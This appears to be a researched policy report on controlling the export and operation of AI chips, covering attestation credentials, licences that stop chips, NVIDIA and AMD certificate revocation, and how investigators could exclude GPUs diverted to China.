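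An exact expiry time would undo the chips' anonymity. At 1.65 renewals a second, only one or two chips in a million share an expiry time given to the second, so a verifier could link all of a chip's reports from the same week, and the issuer could look up which chip sent them. If credentials show only the day, about 143,000 of the million chips share each date, but in a group of 10,000 chips only about 1,400 do.

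All the credentials could instead expire at the same moment, such as midnight on Sunday. If chips collected the next week's credential at random times during the current week, traffic would stay at 1.65 renewals a second. But if the issuer began to distrust a chip that had already renewed, that chip would remain valid until the end of the following week. The delay would average seven days and could approach fourteen. Collecting credentials only on the last day of the week would reduce the average to four days and the maximum to eight, but would raise traffic on that day to 11.6 renewals a second.

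The time of a renewal can also help identify a chip. Suppose a chip renews only when it needs to attest, and a verifier receives its report two seconds later. Only about three chips renewed in those two seconds, so the issuer and the verifier could compare records and narrow the report's source to those chips. A chip can avoid this by renewing at a random time well before it needs the new credential.

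Small batches have a similar effect. If a company takes 40 machines out of storage and they are the first to enrol in a new group, the group's first reports could have come only from those 40. The issuer could wait until several thousand chips have joined before letting verifiers use the group's key. A dishonest issuer could also make a batch of one by giving a single chip its own public key. To prevent this, chips can refuse any key that the issuer has not published for everyone.

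### Licences that stop the chip

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed an operating licence that a maker could add to AI chips through a firmware update. He built on earlier proposals for "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a licence from a regulator. Each licence is a small signed file with the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

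1. At start-up, the chip looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the device number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in 6.8 days. If the owner switches the chip off sooner, the chip loses the remaining cycles, so Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip.

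In this design the chip checks the regulator's signature, whereas in attestation a verifier checks the chip's signature. The regulator knows which chip each licence is for, but the chip doesn't have to show the licence to its customers. A chip could therefore run under an identifiable licence and still attest anonymously.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so they could block a command to stop. They would gain nothing by blocking a renewal, because the chip stops without it.

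The flexHEG design puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. A licence could cover all use of the chip or only certain actions, such as very large training runs. The second processor could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly suggests that a chip in an unauthorised area could deactivate itself or limit its functions.

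FlexHEG would need new hardware, whereas Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support firmware licences within a year. He had no access to the chips' internal designs and relied on NVIDIA's public description of security features in its H100 accelerator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licensing alongside flexHEG to reduce risk sooner.

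Operating licences would work well against diverted chips, because a stolen chip would stop once its stored licences ran out, and a smuggler would have to obtain new ones under false pretences. But a data centre that had secretly sold its chips could keep applying for licences and email them to the buyer. Petrie therefore proposes unannounced inspections, after which the regulator would refuse licences for missing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests renewing a licence only after auditors have received evidence that the owner kept to the agreed uses.

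Chips that smugglers already hold are harder to bring under licensing, because smugglers have no reason to install firmware that requires a licence. For lawful owners, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of their warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

### Thieves who renew

A thief with an extracted attestation key can renew the chip's credential if renewal requires only that key. Renewal should therefore require a second secret, as it did when Intel moved updated processors to new EPID groups. A thief who has both secrets can still renew, but if the issuer allows each chip one renewal per period, the thief and the owner can't both renew. The issuer will refuse whoever applies second, and an honest owner who is refused will complain. This limit doesn't help if the thief owns the chip.

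If the issuer posts credential updates on a public board, a thief who has copied the whole credential can download the same updates as the owner without making a request that anyone could notice. The issuer could encrypt each update to a second key in the chip, so that a thief with only the credential couldn't use the update.

Only the regulator can sign operating licences, so stealing a chip's attestation key doesn't let anyone create them. But someone who steals the regulator's key could create licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

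A smuggler may find it easier to attack the licence check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how an attacker could load modified firmware and disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks the maker's signature. On an unprotected chip, this could make the check pass. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to detect tampering and erase the chip's secrets, and it could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie concedes that firmware licences alone would not stop physical attacks, but he expects them to be difficult to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

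### Wrong clocks and reused licences

A chip doesn't need a clock to use an expiring attestation credential, because the verifier checks the date. A verifier whose clock is a day slow will accept expired credentials for an extra day. It can avoid this by getting the time from a source it trusts.

Operating licences with an expiry date are more vulnerable, because the chip needs the correct date and its owner may want to give it a false one. In a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, the Illinois congressman Bill Foster describes six-month licences. The chip would check its licence at every start-up, using a trusted time source on the internet or a protected timer in its own module. If the source is on the internet, the chip should send it a fresh random number to sign along with the time, so that the owner cannot replay an old response. The chip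 should also check its licence while running, because otherwise an owner could start it the day before the licence expired and leave it on.

Foster also warns that NVIDIA's public documents seem inconsistent about whether its accelerators have a debug mode that bypasses secure start-up. He says exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

Petrie's design counts clock cycles, so it doesn't need the date. Because an attacker might interfere with the count, Petrie suggests comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. But an owner can save undated licences for later. Before issuing more, a regulator could require signed evidence that the chip has used its old ones.

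The chip must also keep a record of which licences it has used. Petrie proposes storing this record in fuses, which the chip can burn but not restore, though there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits last just under two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones. Limited fuse space could therefore force the regulator to issue longer licences, which would slow revocation. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number and wait for a signed reply, but it would then depend on the regulator every time it started.

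### Isolated sites and outages

For machines kept off the internet, Petrie says the owner can collect the device numbers, email them to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand. Public credential updates could reach an isolated site the same way.

Pre-issued credentials would make these deliveries less frequent. A site could receive 26 weekly credentials for each chip and need nothing more for six months. The issuer would also learn less about when the chips were in use. But the issuer couldn't take the credentials back, so a chip it came to distrust would remain valid for three months on average, the same as with a single six-month credential.

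For attestation, the issuer could shorten this delay by adding the chip to a revocation list. But a list would not reliably stop a chip with pre-issued operating licences, because the owner could keep the list from reaching the chip. Regulators might therefore reserve large stocks of licences for sites they can inspect.

An outage at the issuer causes the same problem for everyone. If a million chips renew weekly, each at the last moment, about 430,000 credentials expire during a three-day outage. If the chips normally renew two days early, only 200,000 expire. Giving each chip one spare weekly credential would prevent all of these failures, but it would also let a distrusted chip continue for an extra week.

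### Who can refuse a licence

A regulator that can stop a smuggler's chip by refusing a licence can also stop a lawful owner's chip for political reasons. In its August 2025 objection to kill switches, NVIDIA called secret backdoors "dangerous vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A published licensing scheme would not be a secret backdoor, but an attacker who disrupted it could still stop many chips at once.

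Splitting the power to issue licences gives owners some protection. Foster proposes dividing the signing key among six countries so that any four can issue a licence. No single government could then license a chip or shut one down, but any three could together block a licence. Petrie and colleagues also consider accepting a licence from any one of several governments. That would protect owners better, but a single sympathetic government could keep a smuggler's chips running.

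Petrie and colleagues also suggest a baseline set of permitted uses that nobody can withdraw. For instance, a chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster or run an AI model that authorities had approved. This would limit the harm from an outage or an unfair refusal. However, a smuggler could use the same exceptions, and if the rules had a loophole, it would be hard to make owners install a fix.

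### Foster's licensing plan

In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced AI chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In his 2025 talk, he had said that legislation then before Congress would require only a study of such licences.

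The plan goes further than the Chip Security Act, which Infobae says would help authorities locate diverted chips but not deactivate them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act was still awaiting final passage in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill.

As of 4 December 2026, there were no reports that Foster had introduced the licensing bill or published its text. His party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need Republican votes in both chambers to override a presidential veto.

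The reported plan leaves open who would issue the licences, how long they would last, and what a chip would need a licence to connect to. If the check happens only when a chip joins an outside network, a smuggler could avoid it by keeping the machines offline. A check at start-up, as Foster described in 2025, would also apply to those machines.

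## NVIDIA and AMD: revoking certificates that name a chip or a cloud provider

NVIDIA can already withdraw trust from one of its data-centre chips without any licensing law. Each of its recent graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI accelerators, has its own key and certificate, and verifiers can check online whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. AMD's server processors can attest in much the same way, but AMD also issues keys that name a cloud company instead of a chip. Those keys don't identify the individual machine, which makes it much harder to exclude.

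### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

Customers mostly use GPU attestation with confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware protects their data from the company that runs the machine. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks that a verifier makes. Put in order, they work roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random number of 32 bytes, and the GPU returns a signed report with its certificates.
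2. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root key. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the one in the report.
3. It fetches two signed files of reference measurements from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. One covers the driver, the software through which the computer controls the GPU, and the other covers the GPU's start-up firmware.
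4. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked, including those behind the reference measurements.

The GPU's chain must contain exactly five certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. NVIDIA (2023) lists a root certificate and two levels of intermediate certificates, so the remaining two presumably belong to the individual GPU.

The verifier's results include the GPU's model, a unique identifier and whether its debug facilities are on. A verifier could respond to Foster's worry about a debug mode in exported chips by refusing any GPU whose results show that debugging is on. But if a debug mode let an owner bypass secure start-up, the owner might also be able to falsify the report.

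The customer can send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or check it on its own computer. Checking it locally still depends on NVIDIA, because the local program gets the reference measurements and the certificate status from NVIDIA's servers, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows. Intel's local GPU verifier, which is part of Trust Authority, has the same dependence.

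### Checking a certificate's status

Intel publishes lists of revoked serial numbers for verifiers to download, whereas NVIDIA's tools check each certificate separately, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NVIDIA opened its status service for H100 GPU certificates on 29 July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, and a year later added certificates for the switches that connect GPUs inside a server.

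According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the verifier's query contains the certificate's serial number, hashes that identify its issuer and, optionally, a random number. NVIDIA's server returns a signed answer with the certificate's status and the period for which the answer is valid. The verifier checks that a trusted NVIDIA server signed the answer and that any random number it sent matches the one in the answer.

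| Result | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate | Attestation continues |
| Revoked | NVIDIA has withdrawn the certificate | The remote service returns an error and no attestation result |
| Revoked, on hold | NVIDIA has given "hold" as the reason | The results carry a warning |
| Unknown | The server can't vouch for the certificate | The remote service returns an error and no attestation result |
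| No answer | The verifier can't reach the server | The remote service returns an error, and local tools retry and then abort |

Under the ordinary certificate standard, an issuer can later lift a hold on a certificate. A hold could therefore suit a GPU that NVIDIA suspects has been diverted, while investigators look for it. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, the owner's certificate would work again.

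The last row matters because a smuggler may control the network around his machines. He can't get a revoked GPU accepted by blocking the query, because the verifier aborts if it receives no answer. But an outage at NVIDIA also stops honest customers from completing new attestations, unless they have stored earlier answers.

He could also record a "good" answer and replay it after NVIDIA has revoked the GPU. Including a random number in the query prevents this. Without one, the old answer works until it expires. NVIDIA's sample answer, from September 2024, was valid for 24 hours. If a verifier renews its stored answers every 24 hours and NVIDIA revokes a GPU at a random moment, the verifier will keep accepting that GPU for another 12 hours on average.

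### What NVIDIA can revoke, and on what grounds

Like Intel, NVIDIA can revoke a single chip by the serial number of its certificate. If investigators have only the number printed on a smuggled GPU, NVIDIA needs factory records that match that number to the certificate.

NVIDIA can also revoke many GPUs at once by revoking an intermediate certificate. The verifier rejects a GPU if any certificate in its chain has been revoked, so this would exclude every GPU beneath the intermediate certificate, much like group revocation in EPID. It might be the only option if someone stole an intermediate key and used it to certify GPUs that don't exist.

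If a version of the driver or firmware is flawed, NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind that version's reference measurements without revoking the GPU's own certificate. Owners can then switch to another version. Intel's tables of outdated security levels serve the same purpose.

NVIDIA's attestation guides don't give its grounds for revoking a GPU, and they mention no GPU that it has revoked. Its certificate website has a page for reporting a compromise, so a stolen key is presumably one ground. It is less clear whether NVIDIA would revoke an intact GPU because a smuggler had it. Revoking GPUs would not help against TEE.fail, which attacked the server's main processor.

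### A revoked GPU still computes

NVIDIA advises customers to stop using and replace a GPU whose certificate it has revoked, but the status check doesn't switch the GPU off. Customers who require confidential computing may refuse the machine, though its owner can still train models on it in ordinary mode.

A GPU can fail attestation and still do its work. For example, NVIDIA repaired some Hopper-generation GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. According to NVIDIA, the repaired GPUs worked normally but could fail attestation because older drivers didn't recognise the change. NVIDIA hadn't revoked these GPUs, and a newer driver fixed the problem.

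Device certificates also expire, but NVIDIA doesn't use expiry to recheck whether to trust a GPU at short intervals, as the proposals for weekly credentials would. Its general troubleshooting guide advises customers to replace a GPU whose certificate has expired. Under that advice, weekly certificates would mean replacing the GPU every week, so NVIDIA would need a second, renewable credential to adopt such a scheme.

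### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA can't revoke a diverted GPU until it learns of the diversion. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could help with that, though NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for data centres to track the health of their GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates its general release to May 2026.

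The operator installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server. The agent records the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends the data to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. It can also read the machine's hardware details, network interfaces and identifiers, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. By default, the service keeps the data for 365 days.

The service also checks each GPU's integrity once a day, or whenever the operator asks. The agent obtains signed measurements from the GPU, NVIDIA's attestation service compares them with the reference values, and the operator's dashboard shows whether the GPU passed. NVIDIA supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service monitors Hopper GPUs without signed proof of what they are, so a dishonest operator might be able to invent their data.

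NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that operators use the dashboard to assign machines to "compute zones", such as a country or a data centre. These labels show only where the operator says a machine is. TRT World reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had developed a way to check location independently, by estimating a GPU's position from communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers. According to Infobae, NVIDIA confirmed that it could tell which country a GPU was in.

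In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, to become official NVIDIA partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce GPUs. NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas AI-focused cloud companies to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. NVIDIA said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid reports that NVIDIA gave neither a timetable nor the exact method for checking locations.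 TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

None of these reports links Fleet Intelligence to revocation. When NVIDIA previewed the service, it stressed that the software had no kill switch and couldn't change anything on the machine, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*. The user guide mentions revocation only for the tokens that operators use to enrol new agents.

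NVIDIA could nevertheless connect the two systems. Suppose an auditor visits a data centre and finds that 40 Blackwell GPUs are missing. NVIDIA would already have the GPUs' certificates from their daily checks, so it would know which 40 serial numbers to revoke. Revoking GPUs simply because they had stopped reporting would be riskier, since they might have been discarded rather than sent to China. An operator can remove an agent's credentials at any time, which stops the agent from reporting, and NVIDIA recommends doing this when a machine goes out of service.

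### AMD's two kinds of key

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines on its server processors, offers a choice of two signing keys. The processor derives the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from secrets unique to that chip. AMD derives the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) from secrets it has allocated to a cloud provider, which then loads the key into its machines. This distinction comes from the description of a Linux change that AMD engineer Tom Lendacky reviewed.

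The certificate for AMD's Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) belongs to one physical processor with particular firmware, according to the IETF's wiki. AMD publishes a revocation list for these certificates, and its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS* (2025) describes how to fetch it.

AMD may need several entries to revoke one processor, as Intel does, because the processor's key changes with the firmware version. According to enclaive, a company that sells confidential-computing software, a processor can also compute the keys for firmware versions older than its current one, so AMD would have to revoke the certificates for those keys too.

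The second key identifies the cloud provider. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines an identifier for each provider and a separate AMD signing key for each product line. A customer can use the certificate to confirm that a report came from a particular provider's machine. Intel's certificates don't identify the provider, so Google and others added registries and ownership endorsements. If nothing else in the report identifies the chip, the customer can't count the provider's servers or tell whether they have used the same server twice.

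This privacy is fragile because the customer's virtual machine can specify which of the two keys signs its report. A provider that wants to hide its processors must therefore also prevent customers from choosing the chip's own key.

The provider's key resembles the early TPM design that put the same secret in every chip, except that only one company's machines share it. Revocation has the same problem, because a list cannot block one server's reports without also blocking those of every other server that signs with the same key.

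Suppose a provider has loaded one key into 20,000 servers, and a thief extracts it from one of them. The thief can then pose as any of the 20,000. A verifier can't detect this by noticing the same certificate in several countries, because the provider probably has data centres in several countries. The thief can continue until AMD revokes the certificate, but revoking it stops all 20,000 servers from attesting this way until the provider loads a new key. If each server used its chip's own key instead, AMD would need to revoke only the compromised server.

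The provider can recover without replacing any hardware because it loads the key from outside. AMD would presumably allocate new secret values, and the provider would load the new key into every server except the one that leaked. This amounts to re-enrolment, and the provider and AMD do the work rather than the verifiers.

When a server is diverted but nobody has extracted its key, AMD can revoke the chip's own certificate if it knows the serial number, but this doesn't affect reports signed with the provider's key. The provider has to stop the server from using that key, which its other servers share. Moving the server means switching it off, so its new holder would have to load the key again to use it. If the new holder can do that, the provider has to change the key on all its other servers and have the old one revoked.

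An honest provider that has lost a server has good reason to go to this trouble, but one that secretly sold the server does not. In that case, AMD can only threaten to revoke certificates for the whole provider.

| | NVIDIA's GPU key | AMD's chip key | AMD's provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate names | One GPU | One processor with certain firmware | One cloud provider |
| A thief can pose as | That GPU | That processor | Any machine that shares the key |
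| Who can exclude one diverted machine | NVIDIA or a verifier | AMD or a verifier | The provider |
| Effect on other machines | None | None | They may need a new key |

### Keeping status checks private

The chip's maker learns more from an online status check than from a list download, because each query shows which chip somebody is checking at that moment. NVIDIA (2025) states in its terms for research and development users that it collects the IP address and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. It says it uses this data to run the service, maintain security and solve technical problems, and deletes it when it is no longer needed.

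The terms also mention collecting the GPU's "device unique identity key pair". Taken literally, that would include the private key, which NVIDIA could use to forge the GPU's reports. A status check doesn't need the private key, so the wording is probably just careless.

NVIDIA can also link queries to customers. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an access key tied to an account, and that requests without one would be much slower. If a cloud customer checks a GPU before each job, NVIDIA can record which customer used which machine and when. Intel's EPID service couldn't do this when reports were unlinkable.

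Caching the answers hides much of this from NVIDIA. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each attest once a minute. If every attestation triggers a new query, NVIDIA receives 14.4 million queries a day about the GPUs' own certificates. If a cache at the data centre fetches one answer per GPU every 24 hours, NVIDIA receives 10,000 a day. It still learns which GPUs the company has, but not when they work or for whom. NVIDIA sells a product called Trust Outpost that stores reference measurements and status answers on the customer's premises, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The product is also meant for sites without an internet connection, where someone has to bring in new answers before the old ones expire.

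The operator could also attach a recent answer to each report, a practice known on the web as stapling. The customer then doesn't need to contact NVIDIA about the GPU's certificate. NVIDIA's signature prevents the operator from changing the answer, and the expiry time limits how long they can reuse it. But an answer fetched in advance can't contain the customer's random number, so a verifier that requires that number would reject the answer.

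Checking a processor against AMD's revocation lists is more private. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes how a verifier can store the revocation list for a whole product line, while the operator keeps each processor's certificate on its own server. AMD sees that someone downloaded the list, but not which processor they are checking. NVIDIA could publish a similar list, and it would be small. At about 40 bytes per entry, 10,000 revoked GPUs would take up 400 kilobytes.

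A list or a cache protects the privacy of customers and operators from the chip's maker, but the verifier still sees a certificate that identifies the GPU. To hide the GPU's identity from the verifier as well, NVIDIA would need something like AMD's provider key, and it would then have to rely on the provider to exclude a single stolen GPU.

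## A smuggled AI chip whose key was never extracted

In March 2026, US federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The department doesn't name the server maker, but many observers believe it is Super Micro Computer, which isn't a defendant, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

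Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and often shipped them through Taiwan to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

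The department doesn't say how many chips were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips* reports that researchers traced sales of 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese institutions, or about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 17,000 GPUs, though part of the money paid for the rest of each server.

The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas.

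Sun has since pleaded guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026, that Chang remained a fugitive, and that Super Micro denied any knowledge of the operation.

The smuggling allegations don't involve extracted keys. Genuine GPUs that smugglers divert can still produce valid attestation reports, so anyone who wants to exclude them must rely on something other than an extracted key.

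### What each method needs

A private-key revocation list can't exclude smuggled GPUs whose keys were never extracted, because nobody has the keys to put on the list, unless the maker generated them itself and kept copies, as an EPID issuer could under bulk provisioning.

Revoking a smuggled chip through a signature-based list requires a signature that certainly came from that chip, but investigators usually have invoices, labels and photographs instead. A maker could prepare by having every chip sign a test report in the factory and storing the signature with the chip's serial number. If a chip later disappeared, the maker could add its signature to the list. However, EPID's original issuer-based list can also revoke the chip, using enrolment records and about a third of the computation.

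An issuer that kept those records or Boneh and Shacham's revocation tokens can revoke a chip by its serial number. If credentials expire, the issuer can refuse to renew the chip's credential. If each certificate identifies its chip, as NVIDIA's do, the issuer revokes the certificate directly.

NVIDIA already refuses service and support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. Revoking a diverted chip would add a further obstacle only for a buyer who needs the chip's attestation reports to be accepted.

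### From a crate to a credential

A serial number from a crate or an invoice often belongs to a server, not to the GPUs inside it. The stickers in the Super Micro case, for example, were on servers and their boxes. To revoke the GPUs, investigators would need to connect three records:

1. The server maker's record of which GPUs it installed in that server.
2. The GPU maker's record of which chip is on each GPU board.
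3. The issuer's record of the certificate, enrolment value or token that belongs to each chip.

Suppose an invoice lists one server with eight GPUs. The server maker looks up their eight board numbers, and the GPU maker matches these to eight certificates and revokes them. If either company has lost its records or refuses to share them, the investigators can't complete the search.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes combining a central chip registry with location checks. A registry could hold all three records in one place, but its operator and anyone who stole a copy would know who had bought every controlled chip.

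Investigators can sometimes find a GPU's identifier without any paperwork. In October 2026, the security company Lava reported 32 NVIDIA B300 GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The GPUs' operators had left monitoring software open to the internet, and it displayed each GPU's unique identifier. If NVIDIA can match such identifiers to certificates, investigators don't need the server maker's records. But such monitoring data isn't a signed attestation report, so someone could fake it.

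### Resale, repairs and false records

When an owner resells a GPU, the serial number still leads to the right credential, but the maker's records may show the wrong owner. An auditor who finds the GPU missing from the first buyer's data centre can't tell from those records whether the buyer sold it lawfully or smuggled it.

Repairs can make the factory record of a server's GPUs out of date. Suppose a server left the factory with GPUs 1 to 8. A technician later replaced GPU 3 with GPU 9, and the repair company refurbished GPU 3 and sold it to a university. If smugglers then divert the server to China and the maker revokes the GPUs listed in its factory record, it will revoke the university's GPU and miss GPU 9.

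False paperwork usually hides the buyer, not the serial number. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three defendants named Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that Hao Global, a Houston company, pleaded guilty over exporting and attempting to export at least $160 million in NVIDIA GPUs, in a scheme that used falsified shipping records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traces other routes through universities and Southeast Asian transshipment. Tom's Hardware notes that some of the shipping records C4ADS studied lacked weights or freight costs.

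These tricks delay revocation by hiding that the chips were diverted. A false serial number can do more harm, because investigators may revoke an honest owner's chip if a smuggler copies its number onto his invoice.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of by a key. In small-scale tests, they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. A fingerprint taken at the factory could show which GPU is in a repaired or relabelled server. However, if verifiers could measure fingerprints remotely, they could recognise a chip even if it signed anonymously.

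### Catching dummy servers

Moving stickers from real servers onto dummies makes an inspector believe that the real servers are still in the warehouse, but it doesn't change the records that connect those servers to their GPUs. The inspector can catch the dummies by making the machines attest. He switches on a server, sends it a fresh random number and asks its GPUs to sign it, which a non-working replica can't do.

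He doesn't have to test every server to detect that some are dummies. Suppose 10,000 GPUs are supposed to be in 1,250 servers, and one server in ten is a dummy. If he picks 30 servers at random, he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy. He would then have to check the rest to find out which serial numbers are missing.

Anonymous attestation makes this inspection harder. If the GPUs' signatures are unlinkable, a single genuine GPU hidden in the building could produce the signatures for a thousand dummies. The inspector could prevent this by requiring one basename for the whole inspection, so that each GPU produced its own pseudonym for him to count. But if he counted 9,000 pseudonyms, he would know that 1,000 GPUs were missing, not which ones. To find out, the GPUs that are present would have to be identified, at least to the issuer.

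A smuggler could also forward the inspector's random number to the real server in China. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server is 3,000 kilometres away, the round trip adds at least 30 milliseconds. The inspector can detect this delay if he measures the response time with equipment in the warehouse.

### Excluding 10,000 GPUs

Researcher Erich Grunewald considers shipments of 10,000 GPUs possible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Suppose a chipmaker puts a million GPUs in one EPID group and smugglers divert 10,000 of them.

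If the maker revokes the smuggled chips by signature, every honest GPU must perform about 60,000 exponentiations each time it attests, and the verifier must perform about as many. The proofs add 6.4 megabytes to each report. The 2010 elliptic-curve version is faster, but it takes up to 10 milliseconds per entry, so each report could still take 100 seconds. With an issuer-based list, the GPU and the verifier each need about 20,000 exponentiations in the original scheme.

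| Method | Extra work per report | Privacy of honest owners |
|---|---|---|
| EPID signature list | About 60,000 exponentiations on each side | Chips stay anonymous |
| EPID issuer-based list | About 20,000 exponentiations on each side | Chips stay anonymous |
| Boneh and Shacham's tokens | Up to 10,000 pairings for the verifier | Issuer can trace every chip |
| Weekly credentials | None, but every chip renews weekly | Issuer may see when chips renew |
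| A separate group for the shipment | None | Every report reveals the shipment |
| Identifying certificates | One lookup for the verifier | Every report reveals the chip |

A verifier that computes 1,000 pairings a second on one processor core would need ten seconds to test a single report against 10,000 tokens. If credentials lasted a week, a GPU refused a new one would still hold a valid credential for another 3.5 days on average.

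The maker doesn't know in advance which shipment will be diverted, but it could avoid the proofs by giving every shipment its own group from the start. It could then exclude all 10,000 smuggled GPUs by withdrawing one group key. But every report would reveal the GPU's shipment, and a laboratory that bought 16 GPUs would have almost no anonymity left.

Withdrawing the key could also harm lawful owners. If the first buyer had properly resold 2,000 of the GPUs before diverting the other 8,000, the maker would have to move those 2,000 to a new group or exclude them too.

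Random groups of 10,000 GPUs would be a compromise. Each group would contain about 100 of the smuggled GPUs, so an honest GPU would need about 600 exponentiations for a signature list or 200 for an issuer-based list. Its reports wouldn't reveal the shipment.

The maker could also move the 990,000 honest GPUs to a new group. The shipment is below Brickell and Li's 2% threshold for doing this, but for GPUs that attest every minute, re-enrolling once would probably be less trouble than computing 20,000 exponentiations for every report.

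### Lawful owners on the list

Even a low error rate can affect many owners. If 1% of the 10,000 entries are wrong, the maker has revoked 100 lawful GPUs. Many AI servers contain eight GPUs, and a customer may refuse a server unless all eight pass. If the 100 GPUs are in 100 different eight-GPU servers, such customers would refuse all 800 GPUs.

The evidence for diversion can also be ambiguous. Lava warned that the addresses it found didn't prove where the GPUs were, because their operators could have routed traffic through China from elsewhere, and that its finding didn't establish an export violation. Revoking the 32 GPUs on that evidence alone would have been premature. A rule that allowed this would also be easy to abuse, since a competitor could publish someone else's identifiers from a Chinese address.

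Even a GPU known to be in China may be there legally. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States allows sales of NVIDIA's H20 and H200 to China case by case. The rules for other countries can change after a buyer has placed an order. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 that requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The revoker therefore needs to know when a GPU in Malaysia was exported, and under what licence, to tell whether it was diverted.

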